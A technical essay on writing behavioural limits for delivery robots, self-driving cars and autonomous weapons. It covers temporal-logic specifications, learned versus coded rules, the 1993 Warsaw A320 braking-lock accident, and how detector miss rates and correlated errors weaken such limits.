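# Programmed Behavioural Limits in Robots, Vehicles and Weapons: Predictability, Guarantees and Auditing

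## What a programmed limit is and how it differs from learned behaviour

A programmed behavioural limit is a prohibition that people write and an autonomous machine must never break. A delivery company might forbid its robots to leave the sidewalk, and an army might forbid a weapon that selects its own targets to fire near an ambulance. Each limit refers to a condition, a statement about the world that is true or false at a given moment, such as "an ambulance is within 100 metres". When the condition is true, the limit forbids the action, however useful it would otherwise be.

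People choose these limits, and companies make different choices. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Coco 2 delivery robot can travel on streets and in bike lanes "where legal and appropriate", at up to 13 miles per hour. Someone then has to define "appropriate" in terms a computer can evaluate.

The other way to keep a robot on the sidewalk is to train it on examples. This produces a learned policy, a mapping from sensor data to action whose details come from training rather than written instructions. The policy may keep the robot on the sidewalk for years even though nobody wrote a rule about sidewalks into it. Many current machines combine the two methods, so it helps to know where in the machine a written limit can go.

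### The stages of an autonomous machine

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), describes an autonomous system as a closed loop of sensing, thinking and acting. For a vehicle, thinking can be divided into predicting and planning. In a delivery robot, software uses data from cameras and a laser scanner to locate kerbs, people and dogs. Other software estimates where the people and dogs will be in a few seconds. A planner then picks a trajectory (a path with timings), and a controller turns this into commands for the wheels and brakes.

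*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an experimental driving network from the robotaxi company Waymo in which these stages are clearly separated. A perception system drew the scene from above as a stack of simple images, showing lanes and stop signs from a stored map, the state of the traffic lights, and a box for each other road user. From these images, the network predicted the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart. A separate controller converted the positions into steering and acceleration. The stages are less distinct in Waymo's newer system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its components exchange learned numerical representations that no person designed, but the system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, partly so that other software can check the driving.

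A limit can act at several points along this chain. It can act before the trip begins. Streeter (2026), in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, writes that the sidewalk-robot company Serve Robotics routes its machines only through environments for which it has designed and validated them. A limit can also act inside the planner, which may discard every trajectory that crosses a kerb and then compare the rest. Bansal and colleagues suggested something close to this for their network, which gave a probability for each possible next position. Software could confine the choice to positions that respect the speed limit. A separate component can also inspect the finished plan and reject it. Finally, a limit can act at the end of the chain, as a cap on motor speed or an interlock on a weapon's firing circuit.

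Placing a limit late leaves fewer components after it that could undo it, but the limit can still depend on information from earlier stages. A cap on motor speed needs only a measurement of wheel speed. "Never leave the sidewalk" requires the sidewalk's location, which comes from the sensing stage wherever the check takes place. The ambulance limit may also need the prediction stage, because an ambulance that is 150 metres away at launch can be much closer on impact.

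### Four ways of giving a machine a rule

In the oldest systems, engineers code all the behaviour by hand. The ICRC gives air-defence systems as an example: sensors detect an incoming object, and the algorithm fires if the object's speed and trajectory fall within set ranges. A limit in such a system is the same kind of instruction as the rest of the code. These systems adapt poorly to surroundings their programmers did not foresee, which is tolerable for a gun on a ship but much less so for a robot on a shopping street. Even in 2019, the ICRC noted, self-driving cars generally combined rule-based decision-making with learned image recognition, so their interpretation of images was not coded by hand.

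A second arrangement puts a learned policy inside a coded safety filter, which replaces any proposed action that would break a limit with a permitted one. Streeter describes Serve's robots roughly this way, as a combination of end-to-end learning with a "physics-grounded, rule-based guardrail system". Waymo also has a separate layer that checks every trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) among its techniques. Learned software may therefore make some of the judgments about whether a plan complies with human-written traffic laws, though Waymo's account does not specify how many. A partly learned filter brings back some of the doubts that the filter was meant to remove.

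Engineers can also teach a rule through training. Bansal and colleagues wanted their network to stay on the road, so they added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = (1 / WH) · Σ B(x, y) · (1 − Road(x, y))

Here W and H are the width and height of the overhead image in pixels, B(x, y) is the network's estimate that the car will cover pixel (x, y), and Road(x, y) is 1 on the road and 0 off it. The penalty is zero when the whole predicted car lies on the road, and it grows with the area that lies off the road. Human drivers rarely supply examples of leaving the road, so the researchers created some by changing the car's recorded position by up to half a metre and its heading by up to 60 degrees.

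So someone did write a rule about the road, but it stayed in the training software, and the car carried only the network that training had adjusted. The penalty was also one term in a sum, alongside terms for imitating human drivers and avoiding collisions, and training can trade one term against another. It therefore discouraged leaving the road without prohibiting it. In 20 simulated encounters with a slow car ahead, Bansal and colleagues found that their final model grazed the left edge of the road twice while trying to pass.

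The remaining arrangement is to give a model the rule in words. An operator writes "do not leave the sidewalk" in the instructions to a model that processes images and language and chooses the robot's actions. Anyone can read that instruction, perhaps more easily than code, but it may not control what the robot does. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a trajectory. In one scene, with a red light and pedestrians ahead, a model whose input had been perturbed still wrote, correctly, that the car should remain stopped, but it planned a trajectory that moved the car. This evidence is indirect, because the sentence came from the model rather than an operator. Still, if a model's plan can contradict its own correct conclusion, there is little reason to trust that the plan will follow an operator's instruction.

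### Conforming to a rule and following one

A learned policy that has stopped at every stop sign in its tests conforms to the rule "stop at stop signs", meaning that nobody has seen it break the rule. Whether it follows the rule depends on why it stops. Here, a machine follows a rule when the rule blocks a forbidden action that would otherwise have gone ahead.

Bansal and colleagues explain how a network can appear faultless on recorded human driving but fail when it controls the car. Their network's inputs included the car's recent motion, and its training data came from human drivers, who slow down before a stop sign. A network can therefore learn to stop only when the car is already slowing. When that network controls the car, no human slows it first, so it never stops.

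The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Saul Kripke's version of this old philosophical problem. A person who has never dealt with numbers above 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", a function that matches addition for small numbers and otherwise gives 5. Every earlier sum the person has done fits both functions. Engineers can ignore the sceptic's conclusions about meaning, but a more modest point applies directly to their work. A finite record of good behaviour fits more than one rule, and those rules may give different results in the next case.

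Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, offers a useful refinement, drawing on the philosopher Martin Davies. At one end is the explicit rule, which sits in the code or a database and which the program consults on the way from input to output. At the other is mere conformity. In between is what Davies calls tacit knowledge, where no readable rule exists but some internal structure does the causal work that the rule describes. So a learned policy can follow a rule in the causal sense. It takes a good deal of interpretation to find out whether it does. (There is a stricter sense, which *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes from Wittgenstein, in which only a participant in a practice of evaluation and correction follows rules at all. The causal sense is enough for predicting whether a robot will roll off a kerb.)

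An experiment can separate the two, but more of the same testing will not. Bansal and colleagues first hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples, so that the network had to rely on other cues. They then ran 20 simulated scenarios with the stop signs in place and again with the signs deleted. The network behaved correctly in all of them. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) describes one example, in which the car no longer came to a full stop once the sign was gone. This is decent evidence that the sign caused the stop, but the "sign" was a mark on the overhead map. The experiment did not test how the car would respond to a real sign too new to be on the map.

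Newer networks still have this problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) lists shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the right cue, as an open challenge for driving models that learn the whole task from sensors to trajectory. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six released driving policies on camera images of 246 Singapore street scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. They erased the pedestrian and compared the plans made with and without the person in view. In 787 cases, each a combination of policy, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of the person, so seeing the pedestrian should have changed the plan. With the pedestrian in view, the plan shifted by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those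 cases (1.9%).

This result is not a collision rate, because none of the plans ever drove a car. The researchers also supplied artificial speeds for most of the cases, since the real car had usually been standing still. Nor does a good score show that a policy avoids pedestrians for the right reason. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy that stays clear of pedestrians because it plans short trajectories can score as well as one that yields to them, and one of the six policies they tested typically planned about half the distance that the human driver covered.

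A machine with a rule written in code may still follow a slightly different rule if a learned component interprets the rule's terms. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car with the explicit rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" and a learned component that recognises both. In training, the component may come to report "red light" whenever either one is present. The car still stops every time it should, and the written rule does cause the stop. But if someone then adds an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency when the street is clear of pedestrians, the component's mistaken use of "red light" can lead to wrong and possibly catastrophic actions.

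### What a limit might offer

Someone who argues for written limits may be claiming that they make a machine's behaviour predictable, rule out violations, or let outsiders check it. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. Suppose a robot is meant to stay on the sidewalk, but its code sends it into the road for ten seconds whenever something blocks its way. Its behaviour is predictable and anyone with the code can check it, but the robot still leaves the sidewalk. Now suppose a learned policy steers the robot, and a filter blocks every move over the kerb. Violations are impossible, but nobody can predict which way the robot will steer around a pram. If the manufacturer also keeps the filter secret, outsiders have to take its word that the filter works.

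Written rules tend to be easier to check than learned behaviour. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, judge that symbolic approaches, which include written rules, are "often more transparent and straightforward to verify", while learned ones typically cope better with scale. Waymo gives a similar reason for its separate checking layer, saying that it is hard to understand how decisions come about in a system that learns everything from pixels to steering. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes predictability, which is doing what people expect, from understandability, which is doing so for intelligible reasons. A learned policy with a long clean record might be fairly predictable but very hard to understand.

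A claim that a system rules out violations nearly always depends on assumptions. Farrell and colleagues note that specifications, which are statements of required behaviour precise enough to check, commonly set out what the system will guarantee if certain assumptions hold. For example, a robot "cannot" leave the sidewalk provided that its brakes work and its kerb detector is accurate to within a few centimetres. If the detector is less accurate than that, the robot may leave the sidewalk even though the proof is correct.

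The ICRC distinguishes two senses of predictability. A system is predictable in the narrow sense if people know the process by which it works, and in the broad sense if they know the outcome of using it in particular circumstances. A landmine is predictable in the narrow sense but not the broad one. People know that it goes off when anything above a certain weight presses on it, but not who will step on it or when. The same is true of written code generally. An engineer with the source code can work out what a sidewalk robot does when its detector reports a kerb 40 centimetres ahead. But what the robot does on a given street on a Saturday also depends on conditions there, such as whether a café has put its tables across the sidewalk or snow has buried the kerb.

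Machine learning weakens the narrow sense too, since the developer does not know what the system has learned. A fixed network will usually give the same output for the same input, so an engineer can run it to find the output for a particular input, but has no written rules from which to work out the output for inputs nobody has tried.

A limit that works improves broad predictability only by settling one fact about the outcome, such as that the robot will not be in the road. The rest remains as uncertain as before. A commander who launches a weapon with the ambulance limit can rule out one kind of result, but still does not know what the weapon will hit or when.

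A working limit needs several parts, starting with a written sentence that defines "near" and specifies whether an empty, parked ambulance counts. Sensors and software have to recognise the ambulance, and failing to recognise one that is there is a miss. The limit also needs a place in a priority order, the ranking that decides which rule gives way when, for example, holding fire would leave soldiers exposed to an incoming missile. Some component has to enforce the limit by blocking the shot. The machine then needs a fallback, something to do instead, which is not trivial for a weapon already in the air. There also has to be a record of what the sensors reported, what the software proposed and what the limit blocked. An outside examiner needs this record to establish what the machine did, because the code shows only what it should have done.

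## Writing the limit as a precise rule

A new courier would understand "Never leave the sidewalk", but a computer needs a precise specification. Engineers often write one in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to reason about programs.

Linear temporal logic treats a trip as a sequence of moments, say a tenth of a second apart. At each moment, a basic statement about the robot or the street is either true or false. Letters stand for the basic statements, and the usual symbols join them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if ... then". Three operators add time:

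- G p ("globally"): p is true now and at every later moment.
- F p ("finally"): p is true now or at some later moment.
- X p ("next"): p is true at the next moment.

If S means that the whole robot is on the sidewalk, the limit is:

G S

This formula already contains a decision about which part of the robot it applies to. A robot with one wheel over the kerb breaks it, but would comply if S referred to the robot's centre. This decision would matter even if the robot knew its position perfectly, which it does not.

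### Adding the exceptions

G S confines a robot to the block where it starts, so no delivery company could use it. Florida's statute, in the Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers*, allows robots on "sidewalks and crosswalks". With C for the crosswalk, the rule becomes:

G (S ∨ C)

If C means that the whole robot is on a crosswalk, a robot breaks this rule every time it crosses a street, because for a moment its front wheels are on the crosswalk while its back wheels are still on the sidewalk. C has to mean something like "part of the robot is on a crosswalk, and the rest is on a crosswalk or a sidewalk".

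The repaired rule, G (S ∨ C), still permits a robot to enter a pedestrian crossing against a red light, because it only requires the robot to be on a sidewalk or a crossing. The Machine Record's incident registry entry *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that a robot did this in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company reported up to nine injuries, while *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) omits "up to" in its headline.

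An obvious repair is G (C → W), where W means that the signal shows "walk". But the signal may change while the robot is halfway across, and then the robot breaks the rule whatever it does next. It works better to attach the condition to the moment of entry:

G ((S ∧ X C) → W)

In words, the robot may go from the sidewalk to the crosswalk only while the signal shows "walk". (Starship said that its robot had misread the signal, so a clause like this would not have helped in Tallinn unless the robot recognised the light correctly.)

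Many crossings have no signal. A bill on the Wisconsin Legislature's site requires the operator to ensure that a robot entering a highway yields to motor vehicles. If N means that the crossing has no signal and V means that a vehicle is approaching, W in the formula becomes W ∨ (N ∧ ¬V). Somebody must then decide how close a vehicle must be, in distance or seconds, to count as approaching.

A designer can account for driveways by changing the formula or by redefining one of its letters. Counting driveways as part of the sidewalk changes only the definition of S, but a robot that stops across a garage exit then complies with the rule. Missouri's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, forbids robots to block public rights-of-way, so a careful designer would give driveways their own letter, D, and require the robot to leave them promptly.

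Laws differ on when a delivery robot may use the road, for example to get around a van parked on the sidewalk. Missouri also allows robots on roadways if they do not unreasonably interfere with traffic. In Pennsylvania, according to Yeadon Borough, robots on the roadway or shoulder must travel in the direction of traffic and may use a travel lane only in specific circumstances. The District of Columbia Code's *Personal delivery device operation* allows them on connecting roads only "transitorily" and bars them from sidewalks in the central business district.

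Suppose the company wants its robots to go round the van. With R for "in the road outside a crosswalk" and B for "something blocks the sidewalk ahead", G (R → B) looks right but fails. Once the robot has passed the van, the sidewalk ahead is clear, B is false, and the robot is still in the road. Again the condition belongs at the moment of entry, along with a duty to return:

G (S ∨ C ∨ R)
G ((¬R ∧ X R) → B)
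G (R → F S)

The second line starts from ¬R because a robot could otherwise turn off a crosswalk into the road without passing through S. Allowing robots in the road also leaves a gap in the earlier clause about signals, which covers only robots coming from the sidewalk. A robot already in the road could roll onto a crosswalk against a red light, so that clause needs ¬C in place of S. An exception written for one situation typically changes what the older clauses cover.

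A wheelchair user is now coming the other way. Florida requires robots to yield to pedestrians, and a designer might take yielding to mean stopping. On a sidewalk 150 centimetres wide, a robot 60 centimetres wide that stops in the middle leaves 45 centimetres on each side, which is too little for a wheelchair. If it pulls over to one edge first, it leaves 90. So the clause should require a gap (K, "at least 90 centimetres are free") within a set time, here 50 moments or five seconds, after A ("a wheelchair user is approaching") becomes true:

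G (A → F≤50 K)

On a narrower sidewalk, the robot may be unable to leave the gap without entering the road. It must then violate one of the two duties, and the formulas do not define which takes priority.

G S depended on recognising only the sidewalk. The full rule depends on recognising about nine things, and some mistakes do more harm than they did under G S. A robot that wrongly concludes that something blocks the sidewalk may drive into the road without its software detecting a violation of the limit.

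### Never and eventually

These formulas express two kinds of requirement. G S is a safety property, which forbids something from ever happening. Any run that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the violation. G (R → F S), which requires the robot to return from the road, is a liveness property, meaning that something must eventually happen. Whatever the robot has done so far, some continuation of the run would still satisfy it.

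This is why a finite record can refute only a safety property. A log entry that puts the robot in the road at 14:03 refutes G S. Six hours of entries showing the robot in the road do not refute "the robot eventually returns", because it may still return. No finite log can prove either kind of property for a machine that keeps running; a clean record shows only that nothing has gone wrong so far. The distinction also affects what a monitor can enforce.

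Adding a deadline turns a rule of the second kind into one of the first. F≤50 K is shorthand for "K now, or at the next moment, or at the one after that", and so on up to 50 moments from now, so an inspector can tell from a log of a little over five seconds that the rule was broken. The District of Columbia's "transitorily" sets no number, so an inspector would have to choose one before finding a violation in the robot's records.

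Safety properties alone are easy to satisfy, since a robot that never leaves its depot breaks none of the prohibitions above. Robots can also obey G S and still be a nuisance, because they can block a sidewalk or each other without leaving the sidewalk. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a cluster of Coco's robots that blocked a sidewalk after several of them rerouted at once on leaving their station. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) recounts how a diner in Miami watched two delivery robots block each other until one backed out.

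### Rules with "unless"

Few lawyers or disability advocates will read temporal logic. One alternative is the SLEEC rule, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns that it is meant to express. It has a default and a list of exceptions. For the wheelchair, it might run:

IF a wheelchair user approaches THEN pull to the edge and stop
UNLESS that would leave less than 90 centimetres IN WHICH CASE back up to a wider place

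De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a care robot in a rehabilitation centre and built software that applies them while the robot runs. They also had to define the ordinary words in the rules; for example, they defined "the room is too warm" as a temperature of 26°C or more.

In the software of De Sanctis and colleagues, the last of three "unless" clauses applies only if its own condition and those of the earlier clauses are all true, though someone reading the rule in English might expect it to apply whenever its own condition is true. Under their rule for exercise sessions, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, unless the patient did too few repetitions (it encourages them), unless it has already encouraged them (it asks what they want), unless the exercises have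 caused a physical problem (it suspends the session and alerts a nurse). If a patient finishes every repetition but is hurt, the first exception's condition is false, so the software never reaches the last exception and the robot shows the next exercise.

The researchers chose the sequence so that the robot would respond in proportion, and they leave severe physical problems to its ordinary programming. That may be reasonable, but a nurse who approved the rule by reading it could easily have misunderstood what it does. The same problem can arise when someone puts all the sidewalk exceptions into a single rule. If the wheelchair clause comes after the crossing clause, it applies only at crossings.

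De Sanctis and colleagues tested the software on 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, each paired with the response that the rules require. The software chose that response in all 750, and the robot received it after 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. That delay hardly matters for a care robot, but a delivery robot travelling at the District of Columbia's limit of 10 miles per hour would cover about a third of a metre in the average delay.

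The perfect score is good evidence that the software applies the rules as written. It does not show whether a robot would notice that a patient was hurt, because the researchers deliberately excluded the robot's perception and had the test program supply the conditions directly. The test also could not reveal a missing rule, because the expected answers came from the same nine rules. To find missing rules, the researchers relied on interviews with four specialists, one of whom prompted a new rule about patients who complain of being tired. The researchers acknowledge that the set may still be incomplete.

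### A consistent specification can be the wrong one

Software can check whether the clauses of a specification contradict each other. It can even construct a controller from them, which engineers call synthesis. In *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), Conner, Luzier and colleagues did this for supervisors, the top-level programs that choose a robot's next task when the last one succeeds or fails. Their specifications had this form:

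(assumptions about the environment) → (guarantees about the robot)

The synthesis program treats this as a game between the supervisor and its environment. If some strategy delivers the guarantees against every environment that meets the assumptions, the specification is realizable and the program produces a supervisor. But an "if ... then" statement is also true when its first half is false, so a supervisor can win by making an assumption fail.

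In one simulated job, a robot had to take butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table. Any attempt to drive might fail, so the designers needed to assume that repeated attempts would eventually succeed. Their first formula for this assumption was too weak. The robot had to log each failure before trying again, and under the formula, every logging step counted as a moment when no drive was failing. The formula could therefore hold even if every drive failed, so no supervisor could guarantee delivery.

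The natural repair was a flag, "drive pending", that goes up when the robot starts to drive and comes down only when it arrives. The assumption became:

GF (pending → X arrived)

GF means "again and again, without end", so a drive cannot stay pending forever without an arrival. With this change the specification was realizable. However, the robot can arrive only if the supervisor commands it to drive. If the supervisor stops commanding drives after one failure, the flag stays up forever. The assumption is then false, and the specification no longer requires the supervisor to deliver anything. Conner and colleagues found a trap of this kind, a loop with no way back to the goal, in the supervisors from all 44 trials of this version. In one of them the robot kept trying to put items down and never drove again.

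Neither the size of the calculation nor the time it took clearly indicated that a supervisor contained traps. A separate program that examined each finished supervisor found the traps and kept the flawed supervisors from reaching the robot. The researchers tried adding a requirement to keep retrying, but the false assumption cancelled that requirement too. They got better results with a weaker guarantee, that the robot will reach its goal if only finitely many failures occur.

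What was lost here was liveness, the guarantee that the task would eventually be done. Under the rules of this game, the supervisor must still respect its prohibitions for as long as the environment's starting conditions and moment-to-moment behaviour match the assumptions, so a sidewalk limit would still have held even though the butter stayed in the kitchen. A prohibition can also lapse, however, if it rests on a moment-to-moment assumption that turns out to be false, such as "cars never move while the signal shows walk".

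### The edges of words

A limit can be hard to make precise even before anyone translates it into logic, because its words may not settle every case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled cases and a fringe where someone has to decide, because the rule's writers never considered the case. A judge can decide when the case arises, but a specification returns true or false for every input, so the programmer has already decided, perhaps by choosing a threshold without noticing that it mattered.

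Delivery robots are a fringe case that legislators have handled by decree. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* reports that the state counts the robots as pedestrians and lets them weigh up to 550 pounds (250 kilograms), while Washington state's limit is 120 pounds. Such decrees can raise new questions. Pennsylvania's robots must also yield to all pedestrians, so on a literal reading two robots that meet must each give way to the other. That would produce a standoff like the one in Miami, whatever caused that one.

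Designers have a good reply to Hart because they can choose where the machine goes. On a single campus, a company can map every driveway and decide each doubtful case in advance. Serve's validated routes are one example. Starship also took this approach after the Tallinn crash, when it rerouted its robots around the junction instead of immediately trying to perfect its definition of a red light. Choosing the location works well for doubts about places but less well for what other people bring into them. Starship's explanation for the misread signal, for example, included an illuminated advertisement. How far a designer can narrow the setting depends on how much the operator controls who and what enters it.

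### Warsaw, 1993

A runway is about as controlled a setting as transport offers, and "on the ground" sounds like a phrase without edges. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. The aircraft's software kept two braking devices locked until it was on the ground: the spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, and the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight. The Polish accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) republished, gives the conditions:

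- Spoilers: each main landing gear carries at least 6,300 kilograms, or the wheels on both turn faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).
- Reversers: each main landing gear carries at least 6,300 kilograms.

The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and added about 20 knots to their approach speed. The aircraft came in fast with a strong tailwind. It was banked to the right, so the right side touched down well before the left.

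| Time (UTC) | Distance along runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main gear touches down |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left main gear touches down; software unlocks both devices |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully out |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Full reverse thrust |
| 15:34:19 | about 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

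It hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. For nine seconds and 755 metres the aircraft had been on the ground as the pilots understood it, but not as the software defined it, and the crew had no way to override the lock. (The wheel brakes followed a different rule, based on how fast the wheels were turning. Another account on the University of Bielefeld's site explains that the tyres slid on the water and did not spin up in time.)

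The investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who accepted a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots and did not abandon the landing while they still could. They listed the design of the braking system as a contributing factor. According to Peter Ladkin's summary in *Appendix: Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, they also calculated that at that speed, on that much water, the aircraft needed more runway than it had. Prompt braking might therefore not have prevented the accident, though it would have reduced the speed of the impact.

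The limit held as a safety property, because neither device deployed in the air. But the aircraft also needed a requirement with a deadline, such as "the spoilers are out within two seconds of touchdown". To write it, an engineer would have had to define touchdown. If one wheel on the ground was enough, the requirement would have contradicted the lock in this kind of landing, and a consistency check could have exposed the conflict in the written requirements.

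## Recognising what the rule refers to

The braking software in Warsaw relied on measurements that stood in for "on the ground". Every coded limit has a substitution like this in it. With A for "an ambulance is nearby" and F for "the weapon fires", an engineer can write G (A → ¬F), but the rule that runs is:

G (Â → ¬F)

Â means that the machine's detector reports an ambulance. The rule "never fire near an ambulance" has therefore become "never fire when the detector reports an ambulance". If an ambulance is there but the detector doesn't report it, the weapon can fire without breaking the rule.

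The report can come from several kinds of source, and they fail for different reasons:

| Source | How it would reveal an ambulance | Typical causes of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | Recognises the vehicle in camera images | Glare, smoke, distance, unfamiliar paintwork |
| Stored map and position fix | Marks places where ambulances stand, such as a hospital | The map is out of date, or the ambulance is out on a call |
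| Signal from the ambulance | Carries the vehicle's position by radio | The transmitter is missing, switched off or jammed |

### What a miss rate costs

A short formula gives the number of times a machine will break the limit its designers intended:

expected violations = encounters × miss rate × chance that the machine would otherwise act

Suppose a fleet meets ambulances a million times, its detector misses 0.1% of them, and the machines would do the forbidden thing in 2% of encounters without the limit. The expected number of violations is then 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 20, compared with 20,000 without the limit. The limit prevents 99.9% of the violations, but 20 remain even if the code contains no errors. That would be a very good result if the violation were a robot blocking a driveway, but for a weapon it would mean 20 attacks near ambulances.

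The last factor needs care because it is the chance of acting in encounters that the detector missed, and those encounters are unusual. Smoke thick enough to hide a fire engine may also hide everything else that would have made a car slow down. If the machine would act in half of the missed encounters, the same miss rate produces 500 violations.

### Ten looks at the same ambulance

A camera takes many images a second, so one bad image should hardly matter. If a system has a 0.1% chance of missing an ambulance in each image, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten consecutive images is 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Over a million encounters, the system would almost certainly never miss an ambulance in all ten images.

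A detector's errors may not be independent from one image to the next. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception software, contrasts two reasons why a detector might repeatedly misjudge an oncoming car's position. Errors caused by falling rain can be independent because the drops differ between images, but errors caused by the way the car's surface reflects light will recur in every image because the surface stays the same.

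Suppose half of the 0.1% comes from passing glitches and half from ambulances that this detector never recognises, perhaps because of their paintwork. Ten looks eliminate the glitches, but the machine still misses the other 0.05%, or 500 ambulances in a million, and would do so even after a thousand looks.

Adding another detector runs into the same difficulty. If two detectors each miss a fraction p of ambulances, and their misses have correlation ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the probability that both miss is:

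p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0, both miss one ambulance in a million. With ρ = 0.6, both miss about 600 in a million. A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found correlations close to 0.60 between even the most diverse neural networks it tested, and training the networks to behave independently did not make them independent. Those networks were solving simple classification problems, so the number may not apply to detecting ambulances.

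Different kinds of sensor do better, because sunlight that blinds a camera leaves radar unaffected. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on this in arguing that a car could reach one sensing-related accident per billion hours. It assumes that the errors of its sensing systems are approximately independent. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar (a laser scanner), but argues that they cause different errors, making cameras overlook objects and lidar report objects that do not exist. This is a fair point about weather, but it helps less with faults that enter elsewhere. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to software that freezes or delays data before the sensors' results are combined, and to calibration faults that shift positions while each sensor appears healthy. *Safety integrity framework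 for automated driving* (2025) concludes that designers can often reduce such common factors in perception but not eliminate them entirely.

For a moving machine, consecutive missed detections usually matter most. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case in which a tracker, software that remembers recently detected objects, loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. An average miss rate does not show whether 14 misses will occur in a row. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the vehicle ahead more often reduced collisions only until the car was detecting it about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

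### How well detectors recognise emergency vehicles

Emergency lights are meant to make a vehicle easier to notice, but they can make it harder for detection software to recognise. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated a possible technical factor behind 16 collisions between Teslas on Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles. They used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car with emergency lights on its roof, first switched off and then flashing, and ran four widely used object detectors on the video. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off, but fluctuated when the lights were flashing and fell below 0.4 in three of the four detectors.

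The detectors' confidence followed the lamp's brightness. In a test with another camera, both rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. The misses therefore tend to come in runs, and three trackers failed to keep track of the object through them. At 24 images a second, one cycle of the lamp lasts about 18 images, so a detector that failed for half of each cycle would produce the nine consecutive misses in the worked case above.

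The effect varied widely. Blue lights barely affected one of the detectors, but with red and blue lights its confidence fell below 0.4 in a fifth of the images. The effect was worse in darkness. Feldman and colleagues did not have Tesla's own detector, so their results do not establish what caused the 16 collisions, in which investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. They built a remedy that removes flare from the image and adds a retrained detector. It raised the lowest confidence by 0.33 with two of the detectors.

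Another approach is to look for the light itself. *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on images of European emergency vehicles. At the chosen setting, it found 94.1% of the vehicles in the test images, a miss rate of 5.9% per image, which is 59 times the rate assumed in the example above.

The researchers could have chosen a different threshold, the confidence above which the detector reports a light. At 0.5, the detector missed 2.7% of the vehicles, and 10.7% of its reports were false. At 0.75, it missed 18.4%, and 2.1% of its reports were false. The higher threshold may suit a dashboard alert because it gives the driver fewer false alarms, but enforcing a limit would normally call for the lower one, despite the needless stops. Needless stops would probably be more common than these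 figures suggest, because the test images came from a collection of emergency-vehicle scenes and most streets have no emergency vehicle on them.

Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues also parked a car with a blue light at measured distances from their cameras. The table gives the share of images in which the detector found the light.

| Distance | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 98.3% | 100% |
| 40 m | 63.4% | 99.2% |
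| 50 m | 22.9% | 93.1% |
| 60 m | 6.4% | 59.3% |
| 70 m | 0% | 31.2% |

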